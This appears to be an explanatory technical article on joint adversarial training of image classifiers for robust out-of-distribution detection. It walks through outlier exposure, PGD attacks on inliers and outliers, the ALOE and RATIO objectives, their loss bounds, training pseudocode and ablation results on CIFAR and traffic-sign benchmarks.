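# Joint Adversarial Training on In-Distribution and Outlier Images for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection

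## Detecting unfamiliar images by confidence, and two ways to fool the detector

Joint adversarial training on in-distribution and outlier images trains an image classifier so that its confidence can still help detect unfamiliar images even after someone has tampered with the input. Detection is needed because a classifier has a fixed list of classes and no option for "none of these". A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck, will also assign a photograph of a house number to one of the ten. In-distribution inputs, or inliers, are images from the distribution that the classifier learned to label, and out-of-distribution inputs, or outliers, are images that belong to none of its classes. Out-of-distribution detection means telling the two apart before anyone acts on the label.

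### Confidence as a detection score

The simplest detector needs no extra parts. For an image $x$ and $K$ classes, the network computes $K$ raw scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the confidence. Its minimum is $1/K$, or 10% on CIFAR-10, which it reaches only when every class is equally likely. The detector accepts the image as an inlier if the confidence is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

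Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this score but warned against taking it at face value. Their handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, partly because the softmax uses an exponential, so a small increase in a logit can change the probabilities a lot. Detection can still work if the classifier is usually more confident on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, but a random CIFAR-10 image still received a higher confidence than a random scene photograph 95% of the time.

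That last figure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random inlier scores higher than a random outlier. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed system has to choose one. It can then miss an anomaly by accepting an outlier as an inlier, or raise a false alarm by rejecting an inlier. Raising the threshold reduces missed anomalies but increases false alarms. Another common metric, FPR95, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers.

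FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the joint training method ALOE, count inliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector misses when it accepts 95% of inliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of inliers that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The two papers' FPR95 figures are therefore not directly comparable. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping the positive class and flipping the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

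There is also a theoretical reason to distrust softmax confidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. An input that is scaled up far enough ends up in a region that extends to infinity. As the scaling continues, one logit outgrows the others and the confidence approaches 100%. This happens for almost every starting direction, under a mild condition on the weights. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their colour values are bounded. Still, Hein and colleagues concluded that post-processing the softmax output would not be enough and that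 the training itself had to change.

### Training on auxiliary outliers

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, does this in the most direct way, by including outliers in the training. The outliers that will turn up in use are unknown, so the method relies on stand-ins, the auxiliary outliers. For CIFAR-10 these came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures from the web, after the researchers had removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. The training objective has two terms:

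$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{aux}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The inlier term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class $y$ has a probability near 1. The outlier term is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the uniform distribution. It reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when every class has probability $1/K$, and it grows without bound as any class's probability approaches zero, so a confident prediction on an outlier produces a large loss. The outlier weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to the inlier term. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, chosen to keep the loss of classification accuracy small.

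Ten further epochs (passes through the training data) on this objective raised the average AUROC of their CIFAR-10 classifier from 89.3% to 97.8% and cut the false alarm rate at their strict threshold from 34.9% to 9.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, AUROC rose from 73.1% to 87.9%. Detection also improved on outliers unlike the auxiliary ones. For example, a house-number classifier whose auxiliary outliers were all natural photographs could then flag emojis. However, the researchers had not altered any of these test images.

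### Small perturbations and adversarial training

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, keeping some norm of $\delta$ within a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ so that a person sees no change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few values can change a lot if the rest stay the same. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255 lets each value change by up to one step of an ordinary eight-bit image file.

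Random changes of that size do little, so the attacker looks for a harmful direction. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on robust classifiers. In the $\ell_\infty$ case it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed radius of the original image.
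2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit, and keep all values within the valid colour range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For an attack on the label, the loss is the classifier's own cross-entropy on the correct class. Adversarial training uses the same procedure as part of the defence. Its objective, with $\theta$ for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, is

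$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD approximates by perturbing each training image to raise the loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on those perturbed images. If the inner maximum were exact and the loss were still small, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on that image. PGD finds only a local maximum, so relying on this guarantee in practice requires evidence that other local maxima are not much higher. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist.

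### Raising and lowering the confidence

Unlike an attack on a classifier, an attack on a detector targets the confidence and may leave the label unchanged. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign classifier in a car. The detector rejects a mailbox as an outlier, but a small perturbation lifts the classifier's confidence over the threshold, and the car records the mailbox as a stop sign. This is an outlier attack, and it causes a missed anomaly. An inlier attack perturbs a real stop sign so that the confidence falls below the threshold and the detector rejects it, which causes a false alarm. In both cases a person would still see a mailbox or a stop sign, so the correct answer has not changed.

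Both attacks use PGD but replace its usual loss. For an inlier, Chen and colleagues reduce the cross-entropy between the prediction and the uniform distribution, which flattens the prediction. For an outlier, they reduce the prediction's entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when any single class holds all the probability.

Chen and colleagues also tested their detectors on ordinary adversarial images, which are perturbed only to make the classifier assign a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255 and thresholds that accept 95% of inliers, a detector based on the confidence of a normally trained network rejected 10.75% of these images, and one trained with outlier exposure rejected 12.22%. By their definition, accepting the rest as inliers is correct, because a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after a faint perturbation, whatever label the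 classifier gives it. An outlier detector therefore gives little protection against wrong labels on inliers.

### How badly undefended detectors fail

Chen and colleagues ran both attacks together on CIFAR-10, perturbing inliers and outliers by at most 1/255 per colour value in ten PGD steps. They tested plain softmax confidence, outlier exposure, ODIN and a score based on Mahalanobis distance. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before scoring it. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance between the network's internal features for an image and the average features of each class. The figures below are percentages, averaged over six sets of test outliers.

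| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, inliers and outliers attacked | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, inliers and outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 91.61 | 10.34 | 51.67 | 99.98 |
| ODIN | 93.92 | 28.45 | 25.76 | 93.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.53 | 32.54 | 31.01 | 89.75 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.54 | 25.13 | 4.47 | 99.99 |

Outlier exposure was the best of the four detectors on unmodified images, but under attack it let through nearly every outlier. ODIN and the Mahalanobis score did slightly better under attack, probably only because they faced an indirect attack while the other two faced a direct one. The attack on ODIN and the Mahalanobis score ignored the change that each makes to an image before scoring it.

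An AUROC of 25.13% is much worse than the 50% that random guessing would give. The attack has lowered the inliers' confidence and raised the outliers' so much that a random outlier now outranks a random inlier in about three comparisons out of four. A defender can't fix this by accepting low-confidence images instead. That would give an AUROC of 74.87% on these attacked images but 1.46% on untouched ones, and an attacker who learned of the switch would push the confidences the other way.

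The damage varies with the dataset. On a German traffic-sign benchmark with 43 classes, the same pair of attacks reduced the AUROC of outlier exposure only from 99.92% to 96.09%, but raised its FPR95 from 0.02% to 25.85%. The threshold has to drop to keep accepting 95% of the perturbed signs, and about one outlier in four then gets through. At a radius of 4/255, the AUROC fell to 66.91% and nearly every outlier got through. The damage was much greater on CIFAR-100, where a radius of 1/255 was enough to reduce the AUROC of outlier exposure from 87.73% to 2.94%.

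Perturbing only the outliers can be enough to fool the detector. Augustin, Meinke and Hein did this within an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, the paper that introduced the joint method RATIO. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of outlier exposure fell from 96.5% to 8.7%, and that of a normally trained network from 94.2% to 1.6%. These numbers are lower than those of Chen and colleagues, but the radius is also much larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 1/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of only about 0.22. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) point out in *HALO* that, at equal radii, attacking both sides is a harder test for a detector because the attacker in effect has twice the budget for closing the gap between an inlier and an outlier.

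Newer detectors are still vulnerable to attack. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports high FPR95 under attack for ODIN, entropy scoring, and ASH, which reshapes the network's internal activations. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe state-of-the-art detectors as highly susceptible. They add that detectors that perturb the image before scoring it, as ODIN does, can resist attacks that push the score in one direction but remain vulnerable to attacks that push it in the other.

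### From one-sided defences to joint training

Defences against each attack existed before anyone combined them. Hein and colleagues, working at the same time as the inventors of outlier exposure, first trained a classifier to give uniform predictions on noise images. Its confidence fell on those images but stayed high on others close to them, and covering the area around each image with random samples would have taken too many samples. So they used PGD to find the most confident point within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.3 of each noise image, and trained on that. They named the method adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). It leaves the inliers unperturbed during training, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that it remains vulnerable to inlier attacks.

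Ordinary adversarial training uses no outliers, and for that reason, according to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), it yields robustness on inliers only. Chen and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 partly support this. When inliers and outliers were both attacked at 1/255, a classifier adversarially trained on inliers had an AUROC of 66.73%, compared with 25.13% for outlier exposure. But its AUROC on unattacked images was 87.23%, lower than that of a normally trained network.

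RATIO ("Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution") and ALOE ("Adversarial Learning with inliner [sic] and Outlier Exposure") appeared within days of each other in March 2020. Both methods perturb the inliers and the auxiliary outliers during training. Under the attack that had reduced outlier exposure's AUROC to 25.13%, ALOE reached 91.26%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues treat the two methods as a single objective, with perturbations measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for ALOE and the $\ell_2$ norm for RATIO.

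## The joint objective and what each loss term guarantees

The objective behind ALOE and RATIO adds two worst-case losses, one over labelled inliers and one over auxiliary outliers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{in}}} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{aux}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{out}}} -\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

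The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss, which is the cross-entropy to the true label $y$ at the worst point within ε_in of each inlier. The second term is outlier exposure's loss, the cross-entropy between the prediction and the uniform distribution, taken at the worst point within ε_out of each outlier instead of at the outlier itself. Augustin and colleagues use a separate radius for each term and note that the norms could also differ. The 2022 version of Chen and colleagues' ALOE paper, *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, uses a single radius for both.

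Several earlier methods are special cases of the joint objective. It reduces to adversarial training on inliers when λ = 0, and to outlier exposure when both radii are zero. The version of ACET that Augustin and colleagues use has ε_in = 0. With ε_out = 0, the network trains on perturbed inliers and unperturbed outliers. Chen and colleagues call this variant AOE ("adversarial learning with outlier exposure") and use it to measure how much perturbing the outliers adds.

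### One training step

Each update of the network's weights goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled inliers and a batch of auxiliary outliers.
2. For each inlier, run PGD within ε_in to raise the cross-entropy to its true label.
3. For each outlier, run PGD within ε_out to raise the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution.
4. Compute both losses on the perturbed images and add them, multiplying the outlier loss by λ.
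5. Take a gradient step on the weights to reduce this sum, treating the perturbations as constants.

The original images never enter the loss. The next step needs fresh perturbations, because the update has changed which directions are harmful.

In step 5, the derivative of the inlier loss with respect to the logits is $p_y - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for every other class, so the update raises the true class's logit and lowers the rest. The derivative of the outlier loss is $p_k - 1/K$, so the update lowers the logit of every class that has more than an equal share of the probability and raises the logit of every class that has less. For example, if a ten-class network gives a perturbed outlier a 70% probability of being a dog and spreads the remaining 30% evenly, the derivative is 0.6 for the dog logit and about −0.07 for each of the others, so the update lowers the dog logit much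 more than it raises any other.

### What a small loss guarantees

Suppose that the worst-case loss of an inlier is at most $c$. Then $-\log p_y \le c$ at every point in the ball, so the true class always has a probability of at least $e^{-c}$. The confidence is the largest of the class probabilities and can't be smaller than that of the true class, which gives

$$\text{confidence}(x+\delta) \;\ge\; p_y(x+\delta) \;\ge\; e^{-c} \qquad \text{for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{in}}.$$

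If $c$ is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the true class has more than half of the probability everywhere in the ball, so the predicted label is also correct. For larger losses, the bound on the confidence still holds, but the label may be wrong. For example, a loss of 1 keeps the confidence at or above 37%, but another class could have the other 63%.

For outliers the argument runs from the confidence to the loss. Suppose that the confidence at some point is $m$. The other $K-1$ classes share the remaining $1-m$, and because the logarithm is concave, the loss is smallest when they share it equally. A confidence of $m$ therefore forces a loss of at least

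$$g(m) = -\frac{1}{K}\Big[\log m + (K-1)\log\frac{1-m}{K-1}\Big].$$

This function equals $\log K$ at $m = 1/K$ and increases from there. If the worst-case outlier loss is below $g(m)$, no point in the ball can have a confidence of $m$ or more.

Together the two bounds show when a threshold separates an inlier from an outlier under every allowed perturbation of both. The table gives the limits for ten classes, where the outlier loss can't go below $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

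| Confidence threshold | Worst-case inlier loss must be below | Worst-case outlier loss must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 2.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 4.06 |

With ten classes and a confidence threshold of 0.5, an inlier loss below 0.69 is enough to put an inlier above the threshold, and an outlier loss below 2.67 is enough to keep an outlier below it. A higher threshold allows a larger outlier loss but requires a much smaller inlier loss. With 100 classes, the minimum outlier loss is 4.61 and the limit at a threshold of 0.5 is 5.24, which leaves a margin of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for ten classes.

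These guarantees apply to single images, but training reduces the average loss. A low average still restricts how many images can exceed the per-image limit. If the average worst-case inlier loss is 0.2, at most 29% of the inliers can have a loss of 0.69 or more, because losses can't be negative. If the average worst-case outlier loss is 2.40, which is about 0.10 above the minimum, at most 27% of the outliers can reach 2.67. Neither percentage necessarily holds for new images. The gap between training and new images is wider than usual for outliers, because the test outliers may look nothing like the auxiliary ones.

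### The training attack is not the detector's own attack

The outlier bound guarantees that a small loss rules out high confidence. A large loss doesn't imply high confidence, because the loss also becomes large when the model assigns almost no probability to even one class. The table compares four possible predictions for an outlier in a ten-class problem.

| Prediction | Confidence | Cross-entropy to uniform | Entropy |
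|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equal | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Nine classes equal, the tenth at one in a million | 0.11 | 3.36 | 2.20 |
| One class at 0.779, the other nine equal | 0.78 | 3.36 | 1.01 |
| Two classes at almost 0.5, the other eight at one in a million | 0.50 | 11.19 | 0.69 |

The second and third predictions have the same loss, about 3.36, but a confidence detector with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the second and accept the third. If points with both predictions lie within the radius, PGD on the cross-entropy is as likely to stop at the rejected point as at the accepted one. If it stops at the rejected point, the training step uses a point that could not have caused a missed anomaly and leaves the accepted one uncorrected.

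For their test attack on outliers, Chen and colleagues minimise the entropy instead. Both quantities measure the distance from the uniform distribution $U$. The cross-entropy equals $\log K + \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$ and the entropy equals $\log K - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and depends on their order. A single class probability near zero barely affects the entropy, which clearly separates the second prediction from the third. Like the cross-entropy, though, the entropy differs from the detector's score. The two-way split in the last row has the lowest entropy of the four but a confidence of only 0.50, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would reject it while accepting the third prediction.

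Of the proposed losses, only the one in the original ACET matches the detector exactly. Hein and colleagues perturbed each noise image to maximise the logarithm of its highest class probability, which is the same as maximising the confidence. Augustin and colleagues found this loss harder to optimise and replaced it with the cross-entropy to uniform. They consider the difference small, since the uniform prediction minimises both. One likely reason for the difficulty is that the derivative of the maximal log-confidence stays large near a uniform prediction. With ten classes, it is about 0.9 with respect to the leading logit, however small the lead, so each update can overshoot and put another class in front. The derivative of the cross-entropy shrinks to zero as the prediction becomes uniform.

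There is a similar mismatch for inliers. The training attack raises $-\log p_y$, and it can raise this loss further by making the network confident in a wrong class than by making the network unsure. With ten classes, a flat prediction gives a loss of 2.30, while a confident mistake that leaves the true class at 0.1% gives 6.91. A confidence detector would accept the confident mistake, so it isn't a false alarm. To cause a false alarm, the attacker has to flatten the prediction, as Chen and colleagues' test attack does.

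The mismatch matters only for images whose true worst-case losses exceed the limits above, because within those limits the bounds cover every perturbation, whatever the attacker's aim. For images that exceed them, the result depends on which perturbations were used in training, and a test should attack the score that the detector uses. This is easy to get wrong. For example, the pseudo-code of Lyons Keenan and colleagues labels their outlier attack as minimising entropy, but the formula maximises the cross-entropy to uniform, the same quantity that ALOE's training attack maximises.

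### Why the trained network has no certificate

The bounds depend on the true maximum of each loss within the radius. PGD gives only a lower limit on that maximum, but a guarantee requires an upper limit. A low training loss can therefore mean either that the network is robust or that PGD failed to find the points where the loss is high. Hein and colleagues trained with 40 PGD steps and tested with 200 to guard against searches that were too short, but a longer search of the same kind can still miss the same points.

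The attack's search can fail during training. When Augustin and colleagues trained ACET on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the attack seemed to stop working at some point, and they could not obtain a model with good worst-case detection, so they used the smaller ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 the same thing happened even with ResNet-18, so they left ACET out of that comparison.

Other methods compute a provable upper limit on the effect of any perturbation within the radius. In 2020, Augustin and colleagues judged that such defences were still less robust in practice and less accurate than adversarial training, at least for classification on CIFAR-10. Joint training gives up the proof for better measured results, so the reliability of its robustness claims depends on the strength of the attacks tried against it.

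### Why both terms need an attack

Adversarial training on one kind of input might also protect the other. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this with a simple example in which the inputs are points in a plane. Each of two classes fills a square with sides of 3 units, and the auxiliary outliers fill two more squares of the same size, one to the upper left of the classes and one to the lower right. An attacker can move any point by up to 1.5 units along each axis. The squares are far enough apart that the attacker cannot move an inlier and an outlier to the same position.

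The researchers drew 1,000 training points from each of the three distributions and trained a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units in four ways. The detector accepted points with confidence above 0.9.

| Training | Resists attacks on inliers | Resists attacks on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, no attacks | No | No |
| With attacks on inliers | Yes | No |
| With attacks on outliers | No | Yes |
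| With attacks on both | Yes | Yes |

The network in the table's first row correctly classified and detected all unperturbed points. The second network correctly classified every point an attacker could reach from the inliers, but it accepted some points reachable from the outliers as in-distribution. Only the fourth network had robust boundaries for both classification and detection.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe the fourth network's boundaries as perfect, which can be true only approximately. The areas reachable from the two classes touch along a line. A continuous classifier must pass through 50% confidence between the classes, so a detector with a threshold of 0.9 must reject at least a thin strip there. In the example's loss, which differs slightly from ALOE's, the attack terms penalise any difference between the predictions before and after the perturbation, while separate terms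 train on the unperturbed points. The example is therefore evidence for attacking both kinds of input, not for ALOE's particular loss. It is also weak evidence of how much protection carries over in practice, since real images have thousands of dimensions and real outliers aren't confined to two squares.

### Is a perturbed inlier still an inlier?

The inlier term is based on the premise that a perturbed inlier should keep its label and high confidence. Chen and colleagues build this premise into their problem definition by allowing only perturbations that preserve what the image shows.

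Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) take the opposite view in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced the Mahalanobis detector. They group outliers and adversarially perturbed inliers as "abnormal samples" and want the detector to reject both. On CIFAR-10, they fitted the detector to distinguish ordinary test images from versions perturbed to fool the classifier. Its AUROC ranged from 91.57% to 99.94% across four attacks.

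They also tuned the outlier detector on perturbed inliers instead of real outliers. With house numbers as the test outliers, its AUROC was 95.5%, compared with 99.1% after tuning on real outliers. Perturbed inliers can evidently leave traces in a network's internal features that help find real outliers, even if a person sees no change in the image. Many inlier attacks will succeed against a detector built this way, because it rejects perturbed inliers, which is what the attacker wants.

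Chen and colleagues conclude from a test of nine detectors that in-distribution images perturbed to fool a classifier are closer to inliers than to outliers. The detectors rejected between 4.02% and 12.95% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images and between 0.06% and 8.08% of the perturbed CIFAR-100 images. ALOE rejected 8.85% and 7.32%, respectively. Since each detector rejects 5% of unperturbed inliers, the attack raised the rejection rate by at most eight percentage points.

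This test shows that detectors built for outliers mostly overlook faint perturbations, but it can't show how a detector ought to treat them. An attack meant to change the predicted label often makes the classifier confident in the wrong class, and a detector that relies on confidence will then accept the image whether or not it should count as an inlier. The Mahalanobis detector rejected only 7.13% of the CIFAR-10 images in this test, but Chen and colleagues had fitted it to separate inliers from outliers, while Lee and colleagues had fitted theirs to find perturbed images.

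Whether a detector should reject a perturbed inlier depends largely on what the classifier would do with it. Rejecting a perturbed stop sign is a false alarm if the classifier still recognises it, but the safer outcome if the classifier would mistake it for a speed limit sign. Chen and colleagues' scoring counts both rejections as errors. Where the joint objective succeeds, it eases this conflict between scoring and safety, because an inlier with a worst-case loss below 0.69 keeps high confidence and the right label. Where the loss is larger, an accepted image may have the wrong label, which detection metrics don't measure. Readers therefore need to consider AUROC under attack together with robust accuracy, the share of inliers still classified correctly under attack.

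Hein and colleagues saw it as an advantage of ACET that it sometimes lowered confidence on adversarial versions of inliers, which the joint objective would penalise. More recently, *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* agreed with Chen and colleagues, arguing that treating perturbed inliers as outliers causes many false alarms. The premise that a perturbed inlier keeps its original label holds only while the perturbation is small. Augustin and colleagues point out that with a large enough $\ell_2$ radius, an attack on a robust network can add real features of another class, so the original label may no longer be correct.

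### Should every outlier get a uniform prediction?

The outlier term assumes that the right prediction for an outlier gives every class the same probability. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *AOE* that this discards useful information. For example, a school bus is an outlier for a classifier whose only classes are cats, dogs and trucks, but it resembles a truck far more than a cat. Their AOE stands for Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure and is unrelated to the AOE variant of ALOE described above.

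Wan and colleagues start from the derivative $p_k - 1/K$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ directly on the logits shrinks the gap between logits $i$ and $j$ by $\eta(p_i - p_j)$. Repeated steps therefore pull the school bus's truck score towards its cat score, which they call "over-softening". They also derive an upper bound on the difference in average confidence between inliers and outliers, and infer from it that shrinking the gaps too far makes detection worse.

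The bound doesn't support that conclusion well, so the case for changing the target has to rest on the experiments. Leaving aside its unspecified remainder terms, the bound is highest when every outlier has a uniform prediction, because no prediction has lower confidence. If uniform targets do harm, it must be indirectly, by distorting what the network learns about inliers or unseen outliers.

Wan and colleagues replace the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. They divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. At $T = 1$ the target is the prediction itself, and as $T$ grows it approaches the uniform distribution. The network learns $T$ during training, between 1 and 10. A second loss term pushes the softened prediction towards uniform, so that the target doesn't just reproduce the network's existing prediction.

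In the main comparisons, which used confidence as the detection score, joint adversarial training had a lower FPR95 (here the share of outliers accepted) on unattacked images than ordinary outlier exposure. For CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 19.84% to 17.44% on outliers similar to the known classes and from 13.13% to 10.62% on more distant ones. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 30.73% to 30.09% and from 54.82% to 46.12%, respectively. With some other detection scores, however, FPR95 rose slightly on the similar CIFAR-100 outliers.

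Preserving class similarity may explain only part of the gain. As a control, Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random soft labels, which contain no information about similarity. On the distant CIFAR-100 outliers, this reduced FPR95 to 50.19%, about half of the full improvement, though results varied considerably between runs. On the similar CIFAR-10 outliers, random soft labels reached 19.20%, and most of the improvement required the adaptive targets. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method helps less when the auxiliary outliers barely resemble any known class, because the softened targets are then nearly uniform.

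Using such targets in joint training would weaken the guarantee for outliers. Cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the target. If the target for a school bus assigns 40% to trucks, a network that fits it perfectly has 40% confidence on the school bus, so the detector's threshold must be above 40% even without an attack. With a uniform target over ten classes, that confidence would be 10%.

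The image used to compute the target would also matter. If the target came from the perturbed school bus, an attack that raised the truck probability would also raise the truck's share of the target, so the loss would penalise the attack less. Computing the target from the unperturbed image would avoid this, but the network would still have to keep its predictions for every perturbed copy close to one that already leans towards trucks.

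## ALOE: one small radius for both kinds of input

ALOE trains with the uniform target and uses the same radius for inliers and outliers, 1/255 per colour value by default. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, the German traffic-sign benchmark.

### The training recipe

The classifier is a 100-layer DenseNet, a network in which layers receive the outputs of earlier layers as well as the one directly before them. Each update uses 64 labelled inliers and 128 auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, filtered in the same way as for outlier exposure. In the pseudocode below, F(x) is the network's softmax prediction for x, and CE is the cross-entropy.

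```
radius ε = 1/255, step size α = 1/255
number of steps n = ⌊255ε + 1⌋ = 2, outlier weight λ = 0.5

for each epoch:
    for each batch of 64 inliers x with labels y:
        draw 128 auxiliary outliers z
        start the perturbations δ and γ at random points within the radius

        repeat n times:
            δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient of CE(F(x + δ), y) in δ)
            γ ← γ + α · sign(gradient of CE(F(z + γ), uniform) in γ)
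            clip δ and γ to [−ε, ε]
            clip x + δ and z + γ to [0, 1]

        loss ← mean CE(F(x + δ), y) + λ · mean CE(F(z + γ), uniform)
        update the weights of F with one gradient step on the loss
```

The outlier weight has the same value as in outlier exposure. Training uses a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve.

Training takes 100 epochs on the CIFAR datasets but only 10 on the traffic signs, because Chen and colleagues had greatly enlarged the traffic-sign training set. Some signs are much rarer than others in the original photographs, so the researchers rotated, shifted and changed the perspective of existing images until every class had 10,000 images, for a total of 430,000.

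Each batch has twice as many outliers as inliers, so one pass through CIFAR's 50,000 training images uses 100,000 outliers. Over 100 epochs, the network trains on each inlier 100 times and on at most 10 million different outliers, about an eighth of the collection.

At the default radius, two attack steps of 1/255 are just enough to move a colour value from its lower limit to its upper one, a distance of 2/255. At larger radii, the formula gives fewer steps relative to the distance. With ε = 4/255, it gives five steps, which cover 5/255 of a possible 8/255. With two steps, the attack also computes the gradient only twice. This works well if the loss is nearly linear within the radius, which is more plausible when the radius is very small.

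The short attack keeps the compute needed for training manageable. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so an ALOE update takes roughly three times as much compute as an outlier exposure update.

### The test attack

At test time, the attack has the same radius but more steps and different aims:

| | Attack in training | Attack in testing |
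|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Raise the cross-entropy to the true label | Lower the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution |
| Outliers | Raise the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution | Lower the entropy |
| Steps | 2 | 10 |
| Step size | 1/255 | 1/255 |

The different aims make the test fairer because a network that had only learned to resist its training attack would have less of an advantage.

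However, each step moves a colour value by the whole radius, so the search can jump back and forth without settling on the best point in between. Later tests used smaller steps relative to the radius. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* used a quarter of the radius, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a sixteenth. The large step may not matter much at a radius of 1/255, since an eight-bit file can't store smaller changes.

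Chen and colleagues attacked inliers and outliers together and averaged the results over six sets of test outliers. For the CIFAR classifiers, these were house numbers, textures, photographs of places, two versions of a collection of scenes (one cropped, one shrunk), and iSUN, another set of scenes. For the traffic-sign classifier, CIFAR-10 images replaced the house numbers.

### What each ingredient adds

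Chen and colleagues trained the same network with parts of the method left out to find out which parts matter. ADV is adversarial training on inliers alone, and AOE adds unperturbed outliers. The table gives the AUROC in percent when the attacker perturbs both inliers and outliers by at most 1/255.

| Training | Inliers | Auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
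| Ordinary | Unperturbed | None | 10.34 | 2.39 | 73.27 |
| Outlier exposure | Unperturbed | Unperturbed | 25.13 | 2.94 | 96.09 |
| ADV | Perturbed | None | 66.73 | 41.34 | 94.83 |
| AOE | Perturbed | Unperturbed | 78.39 | 53.80 | 98.35 |
| ALOE | Perturbed | Perturbed | 91.26 | 61.20 | 98.95 |

Outlier exposure and AOE differ only in whether training perturbs the inliers. Perturbing them adds 53 points on CIFAR-10 and 51 on CIFAR-100, by far the largest effect among the three methods that use outliers. AOE differs from ADV by including unperturbed outliers, and it gains about 12 points on each CIFAR dataset. ALOE also perturbs the outliers, which adds another 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100.

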